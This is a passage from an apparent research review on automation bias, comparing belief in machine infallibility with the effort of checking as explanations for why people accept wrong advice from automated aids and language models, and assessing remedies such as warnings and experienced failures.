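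The two subscales correlated only weakly. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which the same person expects near-perfection and then dismisses the machine after an error. If a quarter of people held each belief strongly and the two were unrelated, only about one person in sixteen would hold both. The researchers concluded that the subscales probably measure two separate beliefs.

People who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations did not predict the loss. The researchers therefore suggested that all-or-none thinking represents the schema best. The finding also agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which a single error produced a steep and lasting fall in trust only if the person thought a machine either works or is broken.

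That result is good evidence that the questionnaire measures something relevant to how people react to errors, but it doesn't show that believers over-rely. If behaviour follows trust, all-or-none thinkers who lose trust will accept less advice afterwards, and the subscale will identify people at risk of under-reliance. The participants also worked with automated aids, and someone who stops trusting a machine after one mistake may judge a colleague just as harshly.

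### High expectations and trust

Three later studies seem at first to contradict this result. In two, people worked with a robot in a simulator. The third surveyed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which is meant to stop the aircraft from flying into the ground. In all three, people with higher expectations of automation reported more trust, but all-or-none thinking showed no such relationship.

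The two sets of results concern different outcomes. One is how much trust people have, and the other is how much they lose after an error. A made-up set of trust ratings shows that both patterns can occur in the same people:

| Beliefs | Trust before an error | Trust after it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither belief | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| High expectations only | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| All-or-none thinking only | 60 | 30 | 30 |
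| Both | 80 | 50 | 30 |

High expectations add 20 points to trust both before and after the error, so they don't change the loss. All-or-none thinking doesn't affect trust before the error but adds 20 points to the loss. Which belief appears to matter therefore depends on whether a researcher measures trust in a working system or the loss of trust after an error. The explanation works less well if people rated their trust after seeing many errors, because all-or-none thinkers should have trusted the machine less by then.

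The link between high expectations and trust is also less informative than it looks, because a person who agrees that automated systems can always be counted on has nearly said that they trust them. The two answers would correlate somewhat even if neither affected behaviour. The pilots' answers are more useful in one respect, since they concerned a real system on which their lives might depend, but their trust in it may have been well founded. The study can't show whether the pilots with the highest expectations would have trusted the system when they shouldn't have.

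Attitudes to machines in general don't always predict trust in a particular AI either. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports two studies of trust in several AI applications described to participants. In one study, people's general tendency to trust machines correlated with their trust in every application. In the other, the expected correlations appeared consistently only when the system performed well. A general belief may affect trust less once people have specific reasons to doubt a system.

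The task also affects how well questionnaires predict trust. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) paired 118 people with a simulated robot that looked for threats along a convoy's route. The robot supposedly relied either on physical evidence, such as sensor readings that revealed weapons, or on psychological evidence, such as facial expressions. Several attitude questionnaires predicted trust better when the robot used psychological evidence. A belief score from one questionnaire may therefore predict a person's trust in some machines better than in others. Participants' trust also depended on whether the robot's verdict fitted the visible signs of danger, so they did not simply apply a fixed opinion of robots.

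### Believers who adjust more

People who strongly believe in automation do not necessarily ignore evidence that a machine has become less reliable. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with help from an automated aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it improved or got worse.

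The perfect automation schema predicts the larger response to a decline, but the larger response to an improvement is harder to reconcile with all-or-none thinking. The result fits a graded belief better, provided that the person is open to revising it.

The study also complicates the main prediction. If people with high expectations adjust their trust more when an aid is failing, and their reliance follows their trust, they could end up accepting less of its wrong advice than people who expected less of it. They would be most at risk before they noticed the decline. But the study found these differences in ratings of trust and perceived reliability, so it doesn't show whether the participants who expected most also missed the most weapons when the aid was wrong.

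The difference between participants disappeared when the researchers changed what people thought had caused the errors. The researchers suggest that people who blame automation's errors on something outside it trust it more appropriately, because they learn which situations it handles badly. For example, a screener who blames a cluttered suitcase for a missed knife might check cluttered suitcases more carefully and still trust the aid with the rest. A screener who thinks as highly of automation but blames the software has no reason to check some suitcases more carefully than others. Two people with the same belief score could therefore react differently to the same error.

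### A revised questionnaire

People did not answer the statements in the original questionnaire very consistently. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, wrote new statements for both beliefs, then used one study to group them and a second to check the grouping. Answers to the new statements were acceptably consistent in both studies.

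Gibson and colleagues then compared how well the two questionnaires predicted whether people thought a system was trustworthy, intended to rely on it and endorsed its use. The new questionnaire did about as well as the old one. The comparison didn't measure whether people accepted wrong advice, so it can't show that either questionnaire identifies people who over-rely.

They also describe the schema as high expectations combined with low forgiveness after a system fails. This changes the second belief slightly, because "it is broken" is a belief about a machine, whereas low forgiveness is close to the loss of trust that the belief is supposed to explain. If a questionnaire asks people how they react to failures, their answers may predict their reactions without explaining them. Gibson and colleagues note that high expectations may be closer to a general tendency to trust machines, as the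 developers of the original scale also suggested.

A more consistent questionnaire should reduce random error, but the improvement may be small. If reliability means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of belief score} \times \text{reliability of behaviour score}}$$

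Behaviour scores can be very unreliable because experiments often include only a few wrong recommendations. For example, if people's underlying rates of accepting wrong advice average 36%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each person receives four wrong recommendations, chance accounts for more than half of the variation in their scores, and the reliability is about .46. If the belief score has a reliability of .60, a true correlation of .40 would then appear as about .21, and a researcher would need roughly 175 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

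Raising the questionnaire's reliability to .80 would increase the observed correlation only to .24. Giving each person 20 wrong recommendations instead of four would increase it to .28, even with the less reliable questionnaire. A weak correlation in a short experiment is therefore compatible with a moderately strong effect of belief, but finding no correlation is not evidence of such an effect.

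Researchers can also lose the people they most need to study if they exclude participants who follow an obviously wrong recommendation, as the Berlin researchers did. An experiment on individual beliefs would have to keep these participants and check attention separately, such as with a simple question unrelated to the machine's advice.

### From attitudes to use

Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, studied people who made medical screening decisions with an automated aid. Questionnaires measured traits including personality, attitudes to automation, willingness to take risks and desire for control. These traits predicted how much people said they trusted automation, but did not significantly predict how much they used it.

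This counts against the idea that a questionnaire can easily identify heavy users of automation. It is weaker evidence against the authority hypothesis, since Hass did not use the perfect automation schema questionnaire. Use also differs from over-reliance. Consulting an accurate aid on every case may be using it well, while a person who rarely consults it may still over-rely on it by doing so only on the hard cases, where it fails.

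Studies using an older questionnaire, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, come closer to measuring over-reliance. The scale asks about several kinds of automation, with statements such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." According to Merritt and colleagues, many of these studies found that scores correlated with outcomes such as task performance and error detection. These correlations are more relevant than a correlation with trust, because a person who fails to detect an automated system's error has often made an omission error.

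But the older scale doesn't measure only belief in machines' accuracy. Its developers found that the statements fell into four groups, which they called confidence, reliance, trust and safety, and researchers commonly add all four into one score. A person could score high because they already use a lot of automation, and if they then missed an error, their habits could explain it as well as their beliefs could. Someone could also agree with the statement about cash machines without having excessive faith in them, because a machine really might be the safer choice.

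Belief may also matter more at some levels than at others. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, scored people's trust in AI from their reactions to statements, then recorded how often they switched their answers after seeing an algorithm's advice. Switching did not rise linearly with trust. People with the least trust were the most likely to reject the advice, and the confidence attached to the algorithm mattered less to them than to others.

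This suggests that a low opinion of AI may predict who will ignore it, even if a high opinion is a poor predictor of who will defer too much. A single correlation would hide this difference because it treats each extra point of trust as having the same effect. But switching to the AI's answer can correct a mistake as well as introduce one, so it does not measure over-reliance.

### Evidence from language models

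*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent figure, from an experiment on fact-checking. The 208 participants saw eight claims, along with a language model's verdict on each, its stated certainty and two documents of evidence they could open. For each claim, they chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

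People who reported more trust in the AI used its verdicts more often (r = .425), and trust explained about 18% of the variation in use. This moderate relationship would not identify individuals very well. If both scores followed a normal distribution, about 44% of the most trusting quarter of people would also be in the quarter who used the AI's verdicts most, compared with 25% by chance.

The correlation is also with overall use, which combines right and wrong verdicts. Since half the verdicts were right and half wrong, a participant who used every right verdict and no wrong ones would have the same overall score as one who used half of each. More trusting people might have used more wrong verdicts, more right ones or both. Those who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less (r = −.29), which is some indirect evidence that trust made people less careful. Yazan and colleagues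 likewise found that people's existing views of chatbots affected whether they checked the chatbot's answers. People who check less have fewer chances to catch a wrong answer, but that doesn't show that they accepted one.

Warren and colleagues measured trust after the task, so it is uncertain whether low trust led people to check the AI or resulted from checking it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust came first. Another said that the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence, which suggests that checking lowered their trust. The questionnaire also asked about trust in this particular AI, and a person can form a high opinion of one system during a task without believing that machines in general are infallible.

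The paper's correlations between trust and use of the AI's verdicts need correction or explanation. The overall correlation is reported as .425, but the correlations within the three groups that saw different explanations are all negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35). These figures are incompatible, because the groups differed too little in how often they used the verdicts for combining them to reverse the sign. The three group figures average −.29, the same as the correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so the paper may have reported them under the wrong measure. If so, the overall figure could still be correct.

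Overall agreement may track over-reliance only loosely. In another experiment, reported in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), 228 students could ask ChatGPT about reasoning tasks before choosing a final answer. The correlation between how often their answers matched ChatGPT's and how often they accepted its wrong recommendations was only .48, although the first measure includes the second. If one group of people showed both this correlation and the .425 correlation between trust and agreement, the correlation between trust and accepting wrong advice could be anywhere from −.59 to almost 1.

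However, Ren's figures should carry little weight on their own, because some of them are inconsistent. Among students who used ChatGPT without a prompt to reflect, ChatGPT was right 66.3% of the time. Students matched its answer on 59% of tasks and accepted 62.4% of its wrong answers. By the paper's definitions, their final answers could then be right at most about 51% of the time, but the paper reports 72.4%. Even if the .48 is wrong, overall agreement is still a poor proxy for over-reliance, as the example of persons A and B shows.

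Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring over-reliance in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the version without feedback, a language model that had argued only for wrong answers in earlier conversations persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had argued only for right answers. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

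Participants tended to rely heavily on the models from the start and relied on them less only when they had evidence of errors, as one would expect if people begin with high expectations. This describes the average participant, but the authority hypothesis also predicts that those with the highest expectations gave up correct answers most often. To test this, the researchers would have needed to measure expectations before the first conversation. Instead, they asked participants after the experiment about their susceptibility to persuasion, their opinions of the adviser and their knowledge of the subject.

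The people who best resisted persuasion had a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard about problems. This is a trait of the person, so they might resist a persuasive colleague in the same way. Resisting persuasion also differs from avoiding over-reliance, because someone who resists every argument will reject the right ones too. Still, the result is a reason to measure need for cognition alongside beliefs about machines. If people who enjoy thinking also expect less of automation, how hard people think could explain a correlation between expectations and wrong answers.

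No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people who score higher on Yang and Sundar's machine heuristic scale accept more false answers from a language model. Jung and colleagues' experiment with tweets comes close, but participants did not have to use the tweets to make a decision. In Ballot and colleagues' debates, the AI argued against conspiracy theories, so a larger change of mind was usually an improvement.

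The missing study would not be hard to run. Researchers could give participants the machine heuristic scale, the updated schema questionnaire and a measure of need for cognition a week before the task. Each participant would receive at least 20 wrong answers from a language model, mixed with right ones, and could check any of them. Half the participants would believe that a person wrote the same answers. If belief in machines causes over-reliance, then among participants who think a machine wrote the answers, those who score high on the two belief measures should accept more of the wrong answers they could have caught than low scorers do. This difference should be smaller or absent among participants who think a person wrote them.

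## Belief against effort as the explanation of automation bias

A person can accept a machine's wrong answer without having much faith in the machine. Suppose an accountant has 40 invoices to approve before lunch, and her software has already marked them all as correct. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than three hours. She may suspect that the software has got a few wrong and approve them anyway. According to the effort account, much automation bias happens this way, because people check less when checking is slow, tiring or takes them away from other work, whatever they think of the machine.

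The effort account, unlike belief in infallibility, explains why people accept errors from machines they know are imperfect. The students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, although they knew it was less reliable than their gauges. They also had to follow a moving target, and reading a gauge took attention away from it.

### Where the predictions differ

If people skip checks only to save effort, they should check more when they have less to do, when checking is easier and when they will have to answer for mistakes. Changing the machine's label or letting people see it make an error should not affect how much they check, because neither changes how long a check takes.

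If people skip checks only because they believe the machine is right, labels and visible errors should affect how much they check, but spare time should not. Someone who is certain that a calculator is right has no reason to redo the sum by hand, even with a free afternoon.

Few researchers would defend either extreme, but comparing them helps show what each result rules out. Results on accountability are harder to interpret than results on workload. Mosier and Skitka also proposed that people leave responsibility to the machine, and accountability should reduce automation bias in that case too. If accountability does reduce the bias, that is therefore better evidence against belief as the only cause than for effort in particular.

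### Workload and attention

The best-known evidence for the effort account is the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). People relied too much on an automated monitor when they had other tasks, but when they had nothing else to do, they detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. People who thought the monitor could not fail would have had little reason to watch it so closely. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention.

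However, the monitor's reliability did matter when people were busy. According to Merritt and colleagues, complacency was greatest when the monitor's reliability was high and constant. They also cite a 1993 study by May, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still detected fewer than people who did the task by hand. If workload were the only cause, reliability should not have mattered. Belief could explain why it did, since people who see more failures expect more. But failures may also be easier to spot when they are common, whatever people expect.

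Studies of eye movements suggest that people are short of attention. In one that Merritt and colleagues describe, operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. In other research, moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, where it was easier to see, did not eliminate complacency. The effort people save therefore seems to be mainly the mental effort of following another task.

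Some of Skitka's results fit poorly with the effort account. If students used the aid to save effort, they should have had more left for tracking the moving target, or at least found the session easier. But students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than students without it, and the two groups gave similar ratings of the task's difficulty and of how hard they had tried. The ratings are weak evidence, because each student did only one version of the task and had nothing to compare it with. The tracking result is stronger evidence, although students with the aid may have relaxed a little instead of putting the saved effort into tracking.

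### Failing to check or dismissing the result

A student who follows a wrong instruction from an automated aid may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and decided that the aid was more likely to be right. Belief in the machine could explain both, but a wish to save effort can explain only the failure to look.

Skitka tried to separate these possibilities in three studies with 200 students in total. In one, students imagined flying a plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer showed that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story, which differed in how reliable the computer and gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was. The other studies used similar stories about a car and a nuclear reactor.

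A score of +1 meant that a student always followed the computer, and −1 meant always following the gauges. The averages were 0.01 for the plane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, so students had no general preference for the computer. In the plane story, they usually followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight simulation probably came from failing to check the gauges, since people did not dismiss the gauges when shown both sources.

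But the stories also left students little reason to rely on beliefs about machines. A student who assumes that computers are nearly always right can drop that assumption on reading that this one is right 50% of the time. The studies are therefore good evidence that people don't favour a computer when they know its accuracy, but they can't show whether a belief about its accuracy stopped students from checking the gauges in the simulation.

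A preference for action, separate from belief or effort, may also cause commission errors. In the car and reactor stories, one source recommended doing something and the other recommended doing nothing, and students tended to follow the one that recommended action. The average score for the reactor was 0.36 when the computer recommended shutting it down and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the flight simulation, the aid usually told students to press a button when the gauges implied that they should do nothing. Some students may have followed its wrong instructions because they preferred to act when unsure.

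### Accountability

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight simulation study in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These people checked the automation more and showed less automation bias. Accountability gave them a reason to check but no new information about the machine, so this is evidence that belief isn't the only cause of the bias.

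Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable professional pilots were and found no significant effect on their performance. Airline pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. The researchers found a difference only when they later compared pilots by how accountable the pilots said they felt. That comparison is weaker evidence, because a careful pilot may both feel more accountable and check more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes accountability studies with students and commercial pilots. It mentions considerable research in which accountability reduced other biases, but adds that the effect of accountability on performance was not yet established.

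Kupfer and colleagues tested the effects of accountability and of a warning about errors in the same experiment. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters and used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs. They had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' own pages.

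One group read that similar systems sometimes made errors. Another read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Both groups also read instructions to verify the dashboard's ratings. A control group received only a basic description of the dashboard.

For the first job, participants who had been warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group. Participants who had been told about their responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the control group on any measure.

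The experiment doesn't clearly show that the warning worked better than responsibility, so it favours belief over effort only tentatively. Learning that the dashboard could be wrong increased checking, while responsibility did not, and instructions to verify are unlikely to explain the difference on their own because both groups had them. But the warned group checked significantly more than the control group on only four of 18 measures. On another measure, it spent less time than the control group on the applicants' main pages for the first job (121 seconds compared with 234). The responsibility group opened an average of 10.5 pages of detailed information for that job, which is between the averages for the other two groups.

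Neither instruction led to significantly better choices, but there was little room for improvement, because every group chose more than four of the five best applicants on average. Participants who opened more of the applicants' pages tended to choose better. The researchers removed four people who had finished both tasks unusually quickly. These people may not have taken the experiment seriously, but the effort account applies most to people who rush.

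### Beliefs and attitudes to monitoring

The most direct comparison of belief and effort appears to be a survey of 475 people by Merritt and colleagues. Participants answered questionnaires about automation, including one measuring the perfect automation schema. They then imagined that they were very busy and rated how often they would monitor an automated system in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car.

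Merritt and colleagues also wrote ten new statements, which formed two scales. One measured willingness to hand work over to automation, with statements such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." The other measured attitudes to monitoring, with statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time."

| What the scale measures | Correlation with stated monitoring |
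|---|---|
| High expectations | −.25 |
| All-or-none thinking | −.09 |
| General tendency to trust machines | −.15 |
| Older complacency scale | −.08 |
| Willingness to hand work to automation | −.07 |
| Belief that monitoring is unnecessary or a waste of time | −.38 |

When the researchers used all the existing scales together to predict stated monitoring, only high expectations contributed significantly (B = −0.27), and the scales explained 6% of the variation between people. Adding the two new scales raised this to 16%. Nearly all the increase came from the scale on attitudes to monitoring.

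The paper is inconsistent about what the negative signs mean. It calls the outcome "hypothetical complacency", but participants answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly), so a high score should mean more monitoring. The results section describes people with high scores on the monitoring scale as less complacent, while the discussion describes them as less inclined to monitor. The wording of the statements supports the discussion, because people who agreed that monitoring was a waste of time said they would do less of it. On that reading, people who expected more of automation also said they would monitor it less, as the authority hypothesis predicts.

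The monitoring scale does not measure effort alone, so the 10% of variation it explains beyond the 6% explained by belief cannot all be attributed to effort. One statement on the scale is that watching automation "takes time away from more important or interesting things", which is about the effort of checking. Another is that automation does not usually need much attention when it is running, which sounds more like a belief that it rarely fails. A third is about whether people are likely to watch automation carefully when they have a lot to do, which is almost the same question as the outcome. Some of the correlation probably arose because people answered similar questions in similar ways.

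Willingness to hand over work is a clearer measure of wanting to save effort, and it hardly predicted monitoring. This is only weak evidence against the effort account, because people can be glad to let a machine do a job and still monitor it.

The schema questionnaire also performed poorly. Merritt and colleagues dropped the statements with reversed wording, as the scale's developers had, but the remaining answers still fit the proposed division into two beliefs poorly. The comparative fit index was .86, below the minimum of .90 that researchers usually want. The reliabilities were .69 for high expectations and .64 for all-or-none thinking. After allowing for measurement error, the two beliefs correlated at .60, compared with .05 and .38 in the two original samples.

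With perfectly reliable measures, the correlation between high expectations and stated monitoring would have been about −.33 instead of −.25. The poor fit is a more serious problem, because it leaves unclear whether the questionnaire measured the same two beliefs in this sample as in the earlier ones.

The average score for high expectations was 2.65 out of 5, below the midpoint, while the average for general trust in machines was 3.92. Most participants therefore seem to have trusted machines without thinking them nearly perfect. The study also asked about hypothetical behavior, and a person who says they would constantly watch a self-driving car might be reading their phone after ten minutes. Merritt and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with eye tracking or a measure of how long people take to notice failures.

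### Why saving effort is not enough

The label experiments described earlier are a problem for any explanation based only on effort. Adopting a number takes the same effort whether it comes from an algorithm or a person, yet Logg and colleagues' participants gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Dijkstra (1999) found evidence that people can keep preferring an expert system's advice after seeing it err. This could mean that their belief in the machine survived its errors. But people who agree with a system to save effort would also keep agreeing, since an error doesn't make checking any easier. Agreement with wrong advice therefore shows belief only if people treat a human's wrong advice differently or have an easier option than agreeing.

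*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people did have an easier option. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and they could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank. Some could also get advice from a language model, which the researchers chose because it almost always answered these questions wrongly.

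In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask it declined only 6% and 3%. If they had wanted only to save effort, they should have declined more often, because leaving a blank takes less work than asking an AI and typing an answer. They must have wanted to give an answer, and presumably thought the AI's was worth giving.

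In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, the average gain in cents from giving it is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

Answering therefore pays only if the person is more likely to be right than wrong. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically. Participants who saw it and were playing for money answered 14% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 7% and got the rest wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over six questions. Those without the AI would have lost about 4 cents.

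Confidence ratings help explain why people gave answers that lost them money. In the one experiment that collected them, participants playing for money rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 when the AI was available and 37.7 when it was not. The AI seems to have convinced many people that they were probably right. The ratings are more direct evidence of belief than the answers alone, because people without the AI also answered many questions they should have declined if they wanted to make money.

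Effort and motivation also mattered. In the experiment that reminded people of the payment rule before every question, those playing for money consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who were not. They also answered 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 11% for those not playing for money. But they declined only 8% of the questions, while people playing for money without the AI declined 41%.

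A fluent, specific answer from a stranger might have had the same effect, so the belief may not have been about machines in general. Marcoccia and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison. The belief may also have been reasonable, since newer models often answered most of the questions correctly. They also did not record whether people checked the advice elsewhere, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether trust, saved effort or fluency caused the effect.

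### How belief and cost combine

Belief and effort may work together, because a person who expects few errors has less to gain from checking. Let $\hat r$ be how often the person thinks the machine is right, $q$ the chance that a check would reveal an error, $L$ the loss from an error that gets through, and $c$ the cost of a check, including the time it takes from other work. Checking is worthwhile if

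$$(1-\hat r)\,q\,L > c$$

A stronger belief in the machine makes the left side smaller, and a heavier workload makes the right side larger. Accountability increases $L$, because an error then also damages the person's reputation. Doubling the expected error rate has the same effect on the decision as halving the effort of a check. A researcher who knows only that someone failed to check therefore can't tell whether belief in the machine or the effort of checking was responsible.

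Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an undetected error costs $100 and a check always finds it, but that the accountant now decides whether to check. A check is worth $2 to her on average if she expects 2% of the invoices to be wrong, and $10 if she expects 10%.

| Cost of a check | She expects 2% to be wrong | She expects 10% to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Checks | Checks |
| $5 | Does not check | Checks |
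| $15 | Does not check | Does not check |

Belief changes what she does only when a check costs $5. An experiment in which checking is very easy or very hard could therefore find no effect of belief, even if belief matters a great deal when checking takes moderate effort. This may be why the monitor's reliability made no difference when people had nothing else to do. Watching it took almost no effort, so even a small chance of failure was enough reason to watch.

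If someone believes the machine is infallible, $\hat r$ is exactly 1, the left side is zero, and no penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile. That person would have no reason to check more when the stakes rose or when they had less to do. Workload and payment did change participants' behavior in the experiments, so most of them probably thought the machine was very accurate rather than infallible. A minority could still have thought it was infallible without this showing in the averages.

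People need not do this calculation consciously, and skipping a check can be sensible. Merritt and colleagues cite the 2010 review of complacency for the similar point that it may be rational to attend to manual tasks first when the automation is very reliable. Skipping the check becomes a mistake when the person has misjudged one of the quantities, such as how often the machine errs.

Saving effort can also cause that misjudgement. If 10 of 100 invoices are wrong and the accountant checks 20 at random, she will find about two mistakes. If she assumes the other 80 are right, she will conclude that the software is wrong 2% of the time instead of 10%. Her low estimate gives her a reason to check even less. A researcher who studied her at this point would find that she had great faith in the software and seldom checked it, and might conclude that her faith had come first.

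### An experiment to separate them

To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary belief and the burden of checking independently of each other. They could begin by showing everyone 50 practice answers from an AI with the correct answers beside them. Half the participants would see one mistake, and the other half five. Everyone would then receive the same new answers, some of them wrong, and could check them against a source they knew to be accurate. The source would open immediately for some people, after ten seconds for others and after a minute for the rest, while a second task that paid by the minute continued. The researchers would record every check and pay participants for accuracy.

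If only effort matters, people should check less as the delay gets longer, and the number of mistakes in the practice answers should have no effect. If only belief matters, the number of mistakes should affect checking, and the delay should not. If people weigh belief against effort, both should affect checking, and the practice answers should matter most at some intermediate delay. After the practice, the researchers would also need to ask people how many errors they expect from the AI, because seeing five mistakes might make people more careful in general without changing their opinion of it.

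This design would test beliefs about accuracy, which could matter just as much with a human adviser. To test for a belief about machines in particular, the researchers could tell another group that the same practice answers came from a person. If people then checked the AI's answers less than the person's, neither the adviser's record nor the effort of checking could explain the difference, since both would be the same.

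Another group could see the accurate source beside the AI's answer without extra effort, but not learn how often the AI was right. Skitka's stories came close to this but gave the computer's accuracy as a percentage. If people still followed the AI when it contradicted a source they knew to be accurate, avoiding the work of checking could not be the reason.

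## Whether belief in machine infallibility can be corrected

A remedy for excessive belief in machines works if people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. It is easy to make people reject more of both. For example, if a manager tells staff that their software is unreliable, they may reject more of its right answers as well as more of its mistakes.

Suppose that a system gives a person 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. The figures below are made up.

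| Remedy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected plus wrong advice accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 20 | 1.03 |
| General warning | 75% | 36% | 27 | 1.03 |
| Practice in checking | 90% | 30% | 14 | 1.81 |

After the warning, the person accepts about 5 fewer wrong recommendations but rejects 12 more right ones. The last column shows how well they can tell the two apart. It comes from signal detection theory:

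$$d' = z(\text{share of right advice accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong advice accepted})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Someone who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would have a $d'$ of 0. The warning made the person more reluctant to follow the system, but $d'$ is unchanged, so they are no better at spotting its mistakes. A researcher who looked only at wrong advice would see that the person accepted it less often and would call the warning a success.

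The warning might still be worth giving. In this example, it does more good than harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That would justify encouraging caution, but the person is no better at judging the system.

### Being told about failures and meeting them

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the machine can be wrong. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave this warning to engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated fault-diagnosis aid. They told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. When something broke, the aid named the fault. Depending on the group, it also listed the necessary repairs or carried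 them out once the student agreed. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis, which 18 of 42 students followed despite a warning. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the aid probably caused most of the errors. The warning may have prevented some errors, but the experiment can't show this because every group with the aid was warned.

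The students had mostly checked as instructed, opening on average more than 90% of the readings they needed. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every one. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The warning seems to have led many students to open the right readings without taking in what they showed.

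In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues tested whether it helped to experience a failure as well as hear about one. All the students received the same warning, but for half of them the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| Right diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
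|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of students who had never seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. Experiencing a failure therefore seems to help beyond being told about it. But the result depends on only 11 errors, and with one more among the students who had seen a failure, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Nearly all of the difference came from the shorter session. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the protection lasts.

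The effect on checking did last for the whole two hours of the longer session. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to reach a decision. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less as it returned.

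A researcher who had measured only trust might therefore have concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off. The students' attitude was arguably better than lasting distrust, since they thought well of the aid and still checked it. But a successful remedy must also keep people from rejecting correct diagnoses, and Manzey and colleagues did not report how often these students did so.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Manzey's 2010 review with Parasuraman, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects both experts and novices. The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some students still followed the wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid fail. A remedy that cuts errors from 20% to 5% would still be valuable in a control room.

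### What one failure teaches

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, found that people learned a much narrower lesson from a system's failure than they would if they held a single, general belief that machines do not fail. Any failure should weaken such a belief, so someone whose alarm stays silent during a fault should become more suspicious of everything else the same system does.

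They used a similar spacecraft simulation with 23 engineering students. The aid was meant to raise an alarm when a fault occurred and to diagnose it. All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. For about half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done, so they could not overlook the aid's failures.

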